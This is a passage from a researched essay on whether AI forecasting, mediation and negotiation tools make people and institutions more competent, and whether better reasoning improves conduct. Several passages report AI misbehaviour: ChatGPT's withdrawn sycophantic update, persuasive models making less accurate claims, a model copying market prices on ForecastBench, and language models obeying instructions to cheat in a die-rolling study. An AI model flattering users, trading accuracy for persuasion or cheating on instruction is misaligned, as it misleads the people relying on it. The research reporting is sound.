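The secret police won't need a forecasting service if an ordinary AI model can forecast equally well. Finnveden takes this possibility seriously, citing the "bitter lesson" of AI research that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He also expects AI companies to make their general models much better at gathering evidence and working through long tasks, whether or not anyone cares about forecasting. Much of today's work on special tools may therefore be irrelevant within a couple of years.

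Finnveden would concentrate on work that won't happen by default through general progress. For example, developers could train a model on historical data in date order and test which ways of reasoning best predicted the following decades. They would have to choose this approach before an expensive training run, so somebody needs to find out first whether it would weaken the model. Finnveden also wants forecasting projects inside AI companies, where researchers can use the strongest models and advise the people who make decisions about them.

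If general models do take over, who gets to use these tools will depend mainly on the rules developers set, such as whether a model may help identify the organisers of a demonstration. Other choices will remain with legislatures and courts. An AI arbitrator is of little use if courts ignore its rulings, and an oversight body can't check a ministry's claims against its records without access to them. Forethought expects that continuous access to such records would probably require new laws, and that the institutions under scrutiny might resist those laws.

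## What AI tools have improved so far, and for whom

All four arguments depend on AI tools making people better at getting what they want. The evidence for this is strongest in forecasting, because researchers can eventually check who was right. It is weaker for deliberation and negotiation, where researchers mostly measure whether people like a statement or how two programs split a sum of money.

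### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it research a question before answering. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster how likely Americans were to catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it gave a 7% chance, mainly because more than 200 viruses cause colds and fifty years of vaccine research had failed.

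Researchers commonly grade probability forecasts with the Brier score. They take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. If a health agency's forecaster gives a measles outbreak a 70% chance and the outbreak comes, the score is 0.3², or 0.09. If it doesn't come, the score is 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21, but one who believes 70% and says 90% can expect 0.25.

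AI forecasters are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

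#### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Software generates some of the questions from data series such as share prices. The rest come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model in an earlier round, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

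That gap has nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that if a system from Cassi AI and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%. These results don't prove equality, since a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

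The superforecasters also answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and didn't work in teams, where they do best. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison. It was also writing in April 2026, when the humans still led clearly on market questions (0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI system), but its complaint about teams applies equally to the July result.

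Another weakness of the market questions is that a model can copy the market. The benchmark's managers, quoted by Good Judgment, found that when GPT-4.5 was shown market forecasts, it submitted exactly the same number for 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared each entry with the market price it had received. Among entries with enough resolved questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. If that holds up, a ministry could do about as well by looking up the price wherever a market exists. AI forecasters would then be most useful on the many questions that nobody bets on, such as measles in one district.

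#### Metaculus

Metaculus has a more direct comparison, because its bots and professional human forecasters answer the same questions and the bots can't see the humans' answers. In early 2026 it compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individually, the humans still looked stronger, since nine of the ten beat every bot.

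On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The hundreds of entrants predicted, among other things, the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. The Hindustan Times points out that entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters and that a four-month contest can't test predictions about the next decade. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likens such wins to exhibition results. Still, three separate comparisons now put the best AI systems close to the best human forecasters, which none of them did a year earlier.

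#### Predicting what a policy will do

A government usually wants to know what will happen if it does something. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether language models can predict this for economics experiments. Vivalt gave the models the plans that researchers had registered before running their trials, and asked how large each effect would be. She used only results published after the models' training data ended, and did not let the models search for information.

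On 862 questions from 21 papers, half of the forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, fell within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. (A standard deviation measures how much the outcome normally varies between people.) The average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect every time and 0.035 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. The models' stated uncertainty was also fairly informative, since they tended to give wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. These results show that the forecasts contain useful information, but Vivalt didn't put the same questions to human experts, so we can't tell whether the forecasts are better than a good economist's.

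The effects of war and constitutional reform are harder to predict than the result of a trial, whose plan describes a small, well-defined change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Nobody has had time to check the systems' forecasts over decades.

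Forecasts of AI progress have been especially poor. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some of the experts consulted attribute this to one run of bad luck, since all AI abilities tend to rise together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates fails in this field. Either way, this is a problem for Finnveden's argument about unforced errors, which depends on leaders having accurate beliefs about AI takeover, because even forecasters who excel at predicting things like oil prices may be of little help on that subject.

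#### From forecasts to decisions

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which people forecast better when they could consult an AI assistant, even one the researchers had told to be overconfident. The study couldn't establish why. Perhaps the conversation made people think longer, in which case some of the benefit had little to do with the AI's accuracy.

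None of these results measures whether an organisation then makes better decisions. Telling the Future suggests that producing accurate forecasts may prove easier than working out how to use them. The health agency whose rules forbade it to release vaccine early had trouble with the second task. The evidence so far supports a large gain in one component of competence, accurate beliefs about well-defined events in the fairly near future.

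### Deliberation

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, and published their results in 2024. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people should reason together in public. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse each draft. Members then see the most promising statement and write criticisms, which the system uses to revise it.

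The researchers tested it in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants rated its statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators, and preferred them by a modest margin. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at a little over 56%, where 50% would mean no difference.

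*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups ended up less divided than they began. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, and the revised drafts gave the minority somewhat more weight. The DeepMind researchers thought the machine's main promise was saving time and working at a large scale, rather than mediating better than any human could.

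The participants approved of a statement and moved closer together, but this may not mean they became more competent, because nobody checked whether they had moved closer to the truth. The militia that wrongly fears its neighbours could produce a clear, fair and popular statement of that fear. An AI assistant might even strengthen that fear if it mainly supplied arguments for what members already thought, though one that supplied the missing arguments could weaken it.

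Some critics object to the goal of finding agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises Volpe's argument that a system built for this goal may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas never wanted discussion steered towards consensus. Residents who disagree about a flood wall may need to find out exactly what they disagree about, and a statement that everyone can sign might hide it.

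Later work has found more practical limits. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They were reacting to a description, so they might have felt differently after trying it. But if sceptics stay away, the consensus will leave out a good part of the public.

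*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but even willing participants must find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes a system in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save a great deal of time, but the people represented might no longer learn from one another, and such learning was presumably part of the reason division fell in the British experiment.

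### Negotiation

When AI agents bargain for people, a better agent can close deals that would otherwise have fallen through, or it can get its own side a larger share. Suppose a seller would accept anything above £100 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £140, so a sale creates £40 of benefit to divide. With two mediocre agents, they reach a deal 70% of the time, at £120, and each side gains £14 on average. The seller then gets a stronger agent, and deals go through 90% of the time, at £128. The average total benefit rises from £28 to £36, but the seller now gains £25.20 on average, while the buyer's gain falls from £14 to £10.80.

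In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated language models haggling over consumer products. One model acted for a buyer with a fixed budget and another for a seller who knew the wholesale cost. The choice of model strongly affected the deals, and more capable models generally got better prices for their users. Some agents also made mistakes, such as exceeding the buyer's budget or accepting unreasonable offers. A shopper with a cheap agent could therefore lose money to a retailer with an expensive one without noticing.

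Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents did well on every main measure, while dominant agents were particularly good at claiming a larger share. The competition shows that the user's instructions matter as well as the model, so access to the same model wouldn't guarantee equal results.

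Most of these deals were simulated, and simulated buyers don't have to live with what their agents agreed to. The results also concern ordinary bargaining, in which both sides can walk away. They are very weak evidence about whether AI could help two governments settle a border dispute, where the main difficulty may be that neither can trust the other to keep the agreement.

### Could AI make people's beliefs worse?

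A society can have excellent forecasting systems and still become more confused, because AI also affects everything else people read and hear. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes how this could happen both by accident and deliberately. AI may accidentally make events move faster than people can follow, and produce plausible errors with less effort than it takes to check them. Realistic fake video also makes real video less convincing. A government could deliberately confuse people by generating propaganda tailored to each reader, or by hiding an embarrassing fact among hundreds of readable reports about something else.

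There is good evidence that AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A campaign that chooses the most persuasive system may therefore misinform people without intending to.

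Flattery is a related problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the model had become too agreeable and was endorsing users' bad ideas. OpenAI traced this partly to training that gave weight to users' approval of individual answers. Users noticed the flattery because it was extreme, but a domineering leader with frightened deputies might be happy with a subtler version.

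People may also lose skills they hand over to a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. Patients could also still be better off overall if the AI is always available and works well. The loss of skill is more dangerous where the AI is wrong and people can no longer recognise its mistakes.

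#### Better individuals, worse groups

Even accurate tools could harm collective judgement by leading everyone to make the same mistakes. Suppose five advisers each have a 30% chance of being wrong about whether a neighbouring army will attack, and their errors are independent. A majority of them will be wrong only about 16% of the time. If all five then rely on the same AI system, which is wrong 20% of the time, each adviser becomes more accurate but the group becomes less accurate, because they are now all wrong at the same time.

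It is uncertain whether this is happening. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines correlated errors in AI forecasts and looks for signs that they have spread to human forecasters on Metaculus, but finds none. Those forecasters are experienced and care about accuracy, so they may be much less likely than a tired civil servant to accept an AI system's answers without question. The study also had no control group of forecasters randomly assigned to work without AI.

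*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion between AI systems improved accuracy when the group contained different models, but not when all were copies of the same model. A government could apply this cheaply by consulting several companies' systems, though it would still have to resist listening only to the one it likes.

#### Which way it goes

Forethought thinks AI could make people's understanding much better or much worse, and that the early direction matters because the process reinforces itself. People with good information can recognise good sources and so find more good information, while people who trust a bad source may believe its claims that the good ones are lying. AI adds another feedback loop, since models are trained partly on text that earlier models generated.

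Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives a reason to expect very uneven progress. Developers can check a forecasting tool against events, but they can't check a tool that clarifies moral or philosophical questions that way. If they train such a tool on what users find helpful, it may become merely persuasive. A government might then have excellent estimates of next month's grain price while its citizens' understanding of what the government is for gets steadily worse.

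Present evidence suggests that people who deliberately use good tools to answer well-defined questions are becoming more competent. It is much less clear whether whole societies are. Competence will rise overall only if these gains outweigh the harm that persuasion, flattery and dependence on AI do to everyone else, and nobody has measured both.

### Who has gained so far?

The first customers for AI forecasts have mostly been those who can profit from them. Veniamin Veselovsky, co-founder of the start-up Preseen, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy. Mantic, another start-up, gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry may develop, and has also worked for the British government.

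Some of these gains come at other people's expense. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Winnings on such a market come from other bettors' losses. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon, leaving little chance of profit for ordinary bettors without expensive tools. The public does benefit, because the bets make the market's prices more accurate and anyone can see those prices for free.

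#### Police and protest in China

Security forces are already large customers for AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman asked whether Chinese local governments buy facial recognition in response to protest, and whether it works. They used news data on more than 9,000 incidents of unrest and records of nearly three million government contracts. Local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area, along with equipment such as high-resolution cameras.

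It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced protest, since governments buy most where they expect trouble. The economists got around this by using the weather, which governments don't control. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI, good weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, because those places may also have strengthened their police in other ways at the same time. But it fits the worry that a competent government with bad aims will use AI to pursue them.

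Companies that won a government contract also benefited. They produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. So repression helped pay for technology that other people bought for ordinary purposes. For example, a foreign airport may be able to shorten its queues with tools that a Chinese police department paid for to reduce protests.

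#### The autocrat's information problem

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may leave autocrats worse informed. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, newspapers and angry voters. Autocrats suppress much of this and may hope that machine learning will replace it. But when people are afraid to speak openly, a model trained on what they say will reproduce the resulting distortions.

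Suppose provincial governors exaggerate the harvest because the last one who reported a shortage lost his job. A model trained on their reports predicts plenty of grain. The ruler half suspected his governors of lying and, without the model, might have sent someone to check. Instead, he takes the forecast as independent confirmation and exports grain that his country needs.

This is compatible with the results from China, because the two arguments concern different kinds of information. A camera can identify a protester whether or not he is honest about his opinions, but the government needs people to speak freely to learn why he is protesting or how many others silently agree with him. An autocracy could therefore become much better at arresting protesters while becoming worse at preventing the grievances that lead to protest. This may be the worst combination for outsiders, because the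 ruler's mistakes threaten his hold on power less than they once did.

Rulers won't necessarily fool themselves, though. Forethought describes one future in which powerful states and companies flood the public with distractions and then lose track of the truth because their AI systems learn from the same unreliable information. In another, they keep accurate information for themselves and leave everyone else confused. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely. A government that keeps its real harvest figures in a secret database and trains its own model on them would avoid at least part of the problem that Farrell, Newman and Wallace describe.

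### Cost and access

Forecasts have become very cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that a prediction from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A village council that could not have hired a forecasting team can now buy a forecast of whether its bridge is likely to flood.

Building a good forecaster needn't cost much either. Jeffrey Liang, whose system won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. He could do this because AI companies had already spent enormous sums on the underlying models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. This fits Finnveden's suggestion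 that general models may soon replace many specialised tools.

Cheap access to AI tools helps militias as well as village councils. A company can refuse to serve a customer who uses its model over the internet, but it can't easily control who uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The delay for a particular tool could be longer, because a downloaded model doesn't come with the private data or careful engineering of the best forecasting systems.

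A three-month delay is much shorter than the three-year head start imagined earlier, and hardly long enough to build a vaccine factory. With the same numbers, benign actors would gain 0.04 units instead of 0.48, and the benefit would be gone a year after harmful actors caught up.

Access to the strongest tools may become less equal again. Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that as AI systems take over more research and programming, whoever commits enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. Until now, a good system for tracking misinformation has needed editorial judgement and expert knowledge, which Forethought thinks responsible people are more likely to have. Once computing power can replace much of that work, a well-funded propaganda ministry could build its own version just as fast. AI companies are especially well placed because they have the newest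 models first.

Forethought also worries that an early lead could sustain itself. A hedge fund with the best forecasts makes money, buys more computing power with it, and gets even better forecasts. A ruling party could do something similar with votes. The village council would keep getting better answers for its few dollars, but it might still know less and less compared with the fund or the party.

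## Whether better reasoning makes people and groups behave better

A village council with good forecasts will know more about its bridge but may treat the travellers who camp under it no better. Most of the evidence on whether better reasoning changes conduct comes from people who had no AI tools. Philosophers have compared ethics professors with their colleagues, and have taught students a moral argument and then checked what they bought for lunch. Psychologists and economists have studied people who are good with numbers or score well on intelligence tests, and groups that can discuss a decision before making it. These advantages are quite different and have different effects.

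### People who reason about ethics for a living

If careful thought about right and wrong makes people better, ethics professors should behave at least slightly better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust tested this in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) by surveying professors in five US states. They received replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, a little over half of those they wrote to. Respondents first rated how good or bad various acts were, then reported their own behavior.

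| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate such meat at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Think regularly giving blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Think it is bad not to be a registered organ donor | 60% | 56% | 42% |
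| Have an organ-donor mark on their driving licence | 68% | 65% | 69% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to think that eating mammals is bad. Yet the differences in what people ate at their last evening meal were small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists claimed to eat fewer meat meals a week (4.1 on average, against 5.3 outside philosophy), and more of them said they ate none. But people seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Among respondents who claimed one meat meal a week, 21% had eaten meat the evening before, while accurate answers would have put the figure at 14% at most.

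Schwitzgebel and Rust also measured one kind of conduct directly. Over most of a year, they sent professors three emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists answered an average of 1.9, other philosophers 1.8 and other professors 1.9. Of 122 respondents who claimed to answer every student email, only 31% had answered all three, though some may have ignored the messages because they didn't recognise the names.

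Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in *The Behavior of Ethicists* that ethicists on average behave no differently from the other professors they studied. Their other studies covered behavior such as voting and manners at conferences. Environmental ethicists left less litter in conference rooms, but ethics books went missing from libraries more often than other philosophy books. Surveys in German-speaking countries and in China found similar results on most issues, although ethicists in the German-speaking countries were more likely to be vegetarian.

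This is strong evidence against the idea that skill in moral reasoning reliably makes people act well. It fits better with what Schwitzgebel and Rust call "motivationally ineffectual discovery", in which people work out what is right and carry on as before. It also gives little support to the view that philosophers use their skill to excuse bad behaviour, since ethicists didn't behave worse than others either.

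But people choose their own careers, which makes the comparison less decisive. Someone may go into ethics because she worries about her own conduct, and reflection may then have brought her up to the average. Professors may also take their standards from colleagues. If so, an ethicist's private conclusions would affect her behavior less than her colleagues' habits would.

### Students who study one moral argument

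Students who choose to study ethics may already differ from those who don't. Experiments can reduce this problem, but for a long time there were hardly any. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. They suggested that ethics classes had no overall effect on behavior, but Schwitzgebel thought the research was too limited to support any firm conclusion.

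*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, who is famous for arguing against eating meat, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after studying the subject, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. For one week, some of the students read an article against eating meat from factory farms, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a video advocating vegetarianism. The others did the same with material on giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students.

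Among purchases of $4.99 or more, a threshold that excludes most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the charity group. About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Hardly anyone seems to have become a vegetarian, but the receipts suggest that many students bought slightly less meat.

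The experiment had some weaknesses. The researchers couldn't assign students to the two groups entirely at random, and every teaching assistant who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian. They also gave students a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with a well-advertised vegan menu. In each group, 90% of those who used the voucher bought meat or fish, but only a third of the students used it, so this part of the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

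*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the test with 730 students and both vegetarian and meat-eating teaching assistants. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42%, while a comparison group of students from outside the classes showed no decline. But only 113 of the 730 students had usable receipts, and the comparison group wasn't random.

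Half of these students saw a film with footage from factory farms, and the other half only read and discussed the article. Opinions changed by similar amounts in both groups. The share who called factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 35% to 51% with the film and from 37% to 56% without it. But meat fell from 51% to 37% of the larger purchases with the film, and only from 50% to 47% without it. The smaller drop could be chance, although it was just significant when all purchases were counted. With so few students, we can't be sure that the film made the difference. If it did, argument was enough to change what students thought, but seeing the animals had a larger effect on what they bought.

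It is also unclear how much the students' moral opinions had to do with what they bought for lunch. In the first experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat was only −0.13, where −1 would mean that opinion predicted purchases perfectly and 0 that it didn't predict them at all. Some students may have already thought cruelty to animals was wrong and only been reminded of it, and others may have lost their appetite for meat. In both cases animals would benefit even though the students' values hadn't changed.

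Not every argument worked, either. The charity group had read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to the poor instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards they were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Perhaps they resented being lectured, or perhaps they realised how much they would have to give up. A student can easily swap a chicken sandwich for a cheese one, whereas Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. The researchers didn't track donations, so we don't know whether anyone gave more.

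In an experiment that Schwitzgebel and colleagues also describe, economics students at Occidental College learned about meat's effects on the climate and on their own health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then gradually returned to its earlier level by the end of the year. But later data on more than 100,000 meals showed a fall of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal after three years. Some of these students may have cut back for their own health rather than for the climate.

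### Are clever partisans worse?

A well-known experiment supports the fear that clever people just find better excuses. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked about 1,100 American adults to interpret a table of made-up results. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem.

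| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298) and 84% of the cities without it (107 out of 128), so in these figures gun control goes with less crime. Someone who compares only 223 with 107 may wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime.

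When Kahan and colleagues presented a set of numbers as the results of a skin cream trial, people who were good with numbers interpreted them substantially better than everyone else. When they presented the same numbers as the results of a gun ban, the answers split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. They attribute this to "motivated numeracy", in which skilled people use their skill selectively to reach the answer their side prefers. If they are right, teaching everyone statistics could make political arguments worse.

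Later studies support one of these two claims much better than the other. The first is that people read data less accurately when the result is politically unwelcome. The second is that skill makes this bias larger. Suppose weak reasoners get 50% of problems right when the answer suits them and 40% when it doesn't. If strong reasoners get 75% and 65% right, they are more accurate on both kinds of problem but just as biased. If they instead get 80% and 45%, their skill has widened the gap from 10 points to 35.

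Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large, nationally representative sample of Americans on five contentious issues. People were more accurate when the data agreed with their politics, which supports the first claim. But numerate people were more accurate than others whether or not the data agreed with their politics, and the study didn't find that numeracy made the bias worse. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* had earlier reported much the same. In an email reproduced in Gelman's *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), Kahan objected that calling the earlier study a failed replication was misleading, because it had a different sample size and its participants varied differently in numeracy and ideology. His objection was reasonable for one small study, but it is much weaker against a large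 national sample.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. One large online replication found a pattern like the original. A study that gave 746 people in Western Europe data about immigration found some sign of motivated numeracy, but the most numerate people weren't more polarised. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on data about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever conclusion the data supported.

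On balance, skill doesn't seem to reliably deepen partisan error, and it probably helps people read unwelcome data too. This is encouraging for epistemic tools, since an AI assistant that does the arithmetic should help both sides. It is less relevant to someone like Calhoun, who defended slavery as a positive good by arguing about what was right, not by misreading data. These experiments don't measure whether clever people are better at making that kind of excuse.

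### Groups and self-interest

People often reason better in groups, because one member can catch another's mistake. If better reasoning made people kinder, we might expect groups to treat others more generously than individuals do.

In laboratory games, groups mostly behave more selfishly than individuals. Charness and Sutter (2012) review economic experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* and conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts, which are usually those of someone who cares only about their own winnings. The review's list of suggested further reading includes an experiment by Bornstein and Yaniv on the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second side rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about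 money should accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expects this will offer very little. Bornstein and Yaniv found that groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less.

A group that accepts an insulting offer is less spiteful than an individual who rejects it on principle, and it comes away with more money. But people who reject unfair offers give others a reason to be fair. If everyone became more willing to accept unfair offers, greedy proposers would keep more of the money.

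*Beyond the Group Mind*, by Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, combined 130 comparisons of how individuals and groups behave when both sides have reasons to cooperate and reasons to compete. Groups generally competed more with other groups than individuals did with other individuals. The researchers attribute this to more fear and more greed. Each group expects the other to take advantage of it, and each is more tempted to take advantage first.

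Better reasoning can't fully explain these results. A member who pushes for a larger share also helps her teammates, so she may feel loyal even if she looks selfish to outsiders. Members can also share the blame for a mean offer, since the other side doesn't know who insisted on it. Both effects come from acting in a group, so a person who consulted an AI adviser alone might not become more competitive. But ministries and companies also act as groups, and a tool that helps a cabinet deliberate well could leave it more determined to get the better of another country's cabinet.

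### Why intelligent players cooperate more

The best evidence on the other side comes from games that people play many times with the same partner. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) sorted people into groups that differed in intelligence test scores but were otherwise very similar. Members then played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which works like the arms race described earlier, with defecting in place of building missiles. Higher intelligence greatly increased cooperation in the long run.

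The players didn't need to be kind for this to happen. Suppose each player gets £3 if both cooperate and £1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting. Now suppose that after each round there is a 75% chance of another, and that a player who suffers a defection never cooperates again. A pair will play four rounds on average, so steady cooperation is worth £12 to each. A player who defects in the first round gets £5, then £1 in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so the total is £8. A completely selfish player who can work this out will therefore cooperate.

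If the chance of another round is only 40%, cooperation is worth £5 and defection about £5.67, so the same selfish player will defect. With these payoffs, cooperation pays more whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

In the real experiment, intelligence had a strong effect when players had to weigh a gain now against a larger loss later, as we would expect if intelligence helped them foresee the loss. When Proto and colleagues also grouped people by personality, the more agreeable players cooperated more at first, but the difference didn't last. So in this setting, good judgement supported cooperation for longer than a friendly disposition did.

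A society whose members can all see that far ahead should waste less on quarrels. But this benefit depends on meeting again, and on a partner who can retaliate. Players in the game have no selfish reason to be decent to a caged hen or a prisoner, and the same patience would help five cement companies keep their prices high.

Intelligence doesn't always help, even between the players themselves. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted partners with lower intelligence scores less. In another game, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, some of the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they liked best. Something similar might happen between people who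 have strong AI advisers and people who don't, if everybody knows who has one.

### When AI does the reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had language models play these games and compared models that answer at once with models that reason step by step first. In one game, each player had 100 points and could either keep them or put them all into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so each player gains by keeping the points. But if everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200.

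GPT-4o, which didn't reason first, contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o to reason first also made it contribute much less. This resembles what Charness and Sutter found for groups, where more deliberation led to more self-interested choices. But in repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total, the reverse of what happened with intelligent people. The models may have treated the game as a puzzle with a correct answer, without accounting for what their partners would do next.

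All of these models are now out of date, and developers can train a model to reason with different aims, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how current models would play. The experiment is better evidence that adding reasoning to a system doesn't by itself make it more cooperative.

People may also behave less honestly when they delegate to AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, had people roll a die and report the result, with more money for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they left the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Few people wanted to type a false number, but many were willing to ask for profit and let the machine work out what that required. The language models in the study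 also obeyed clear instructions to cheat much more often than human assistants did, unless the researchers added an explicit ban on cheating.

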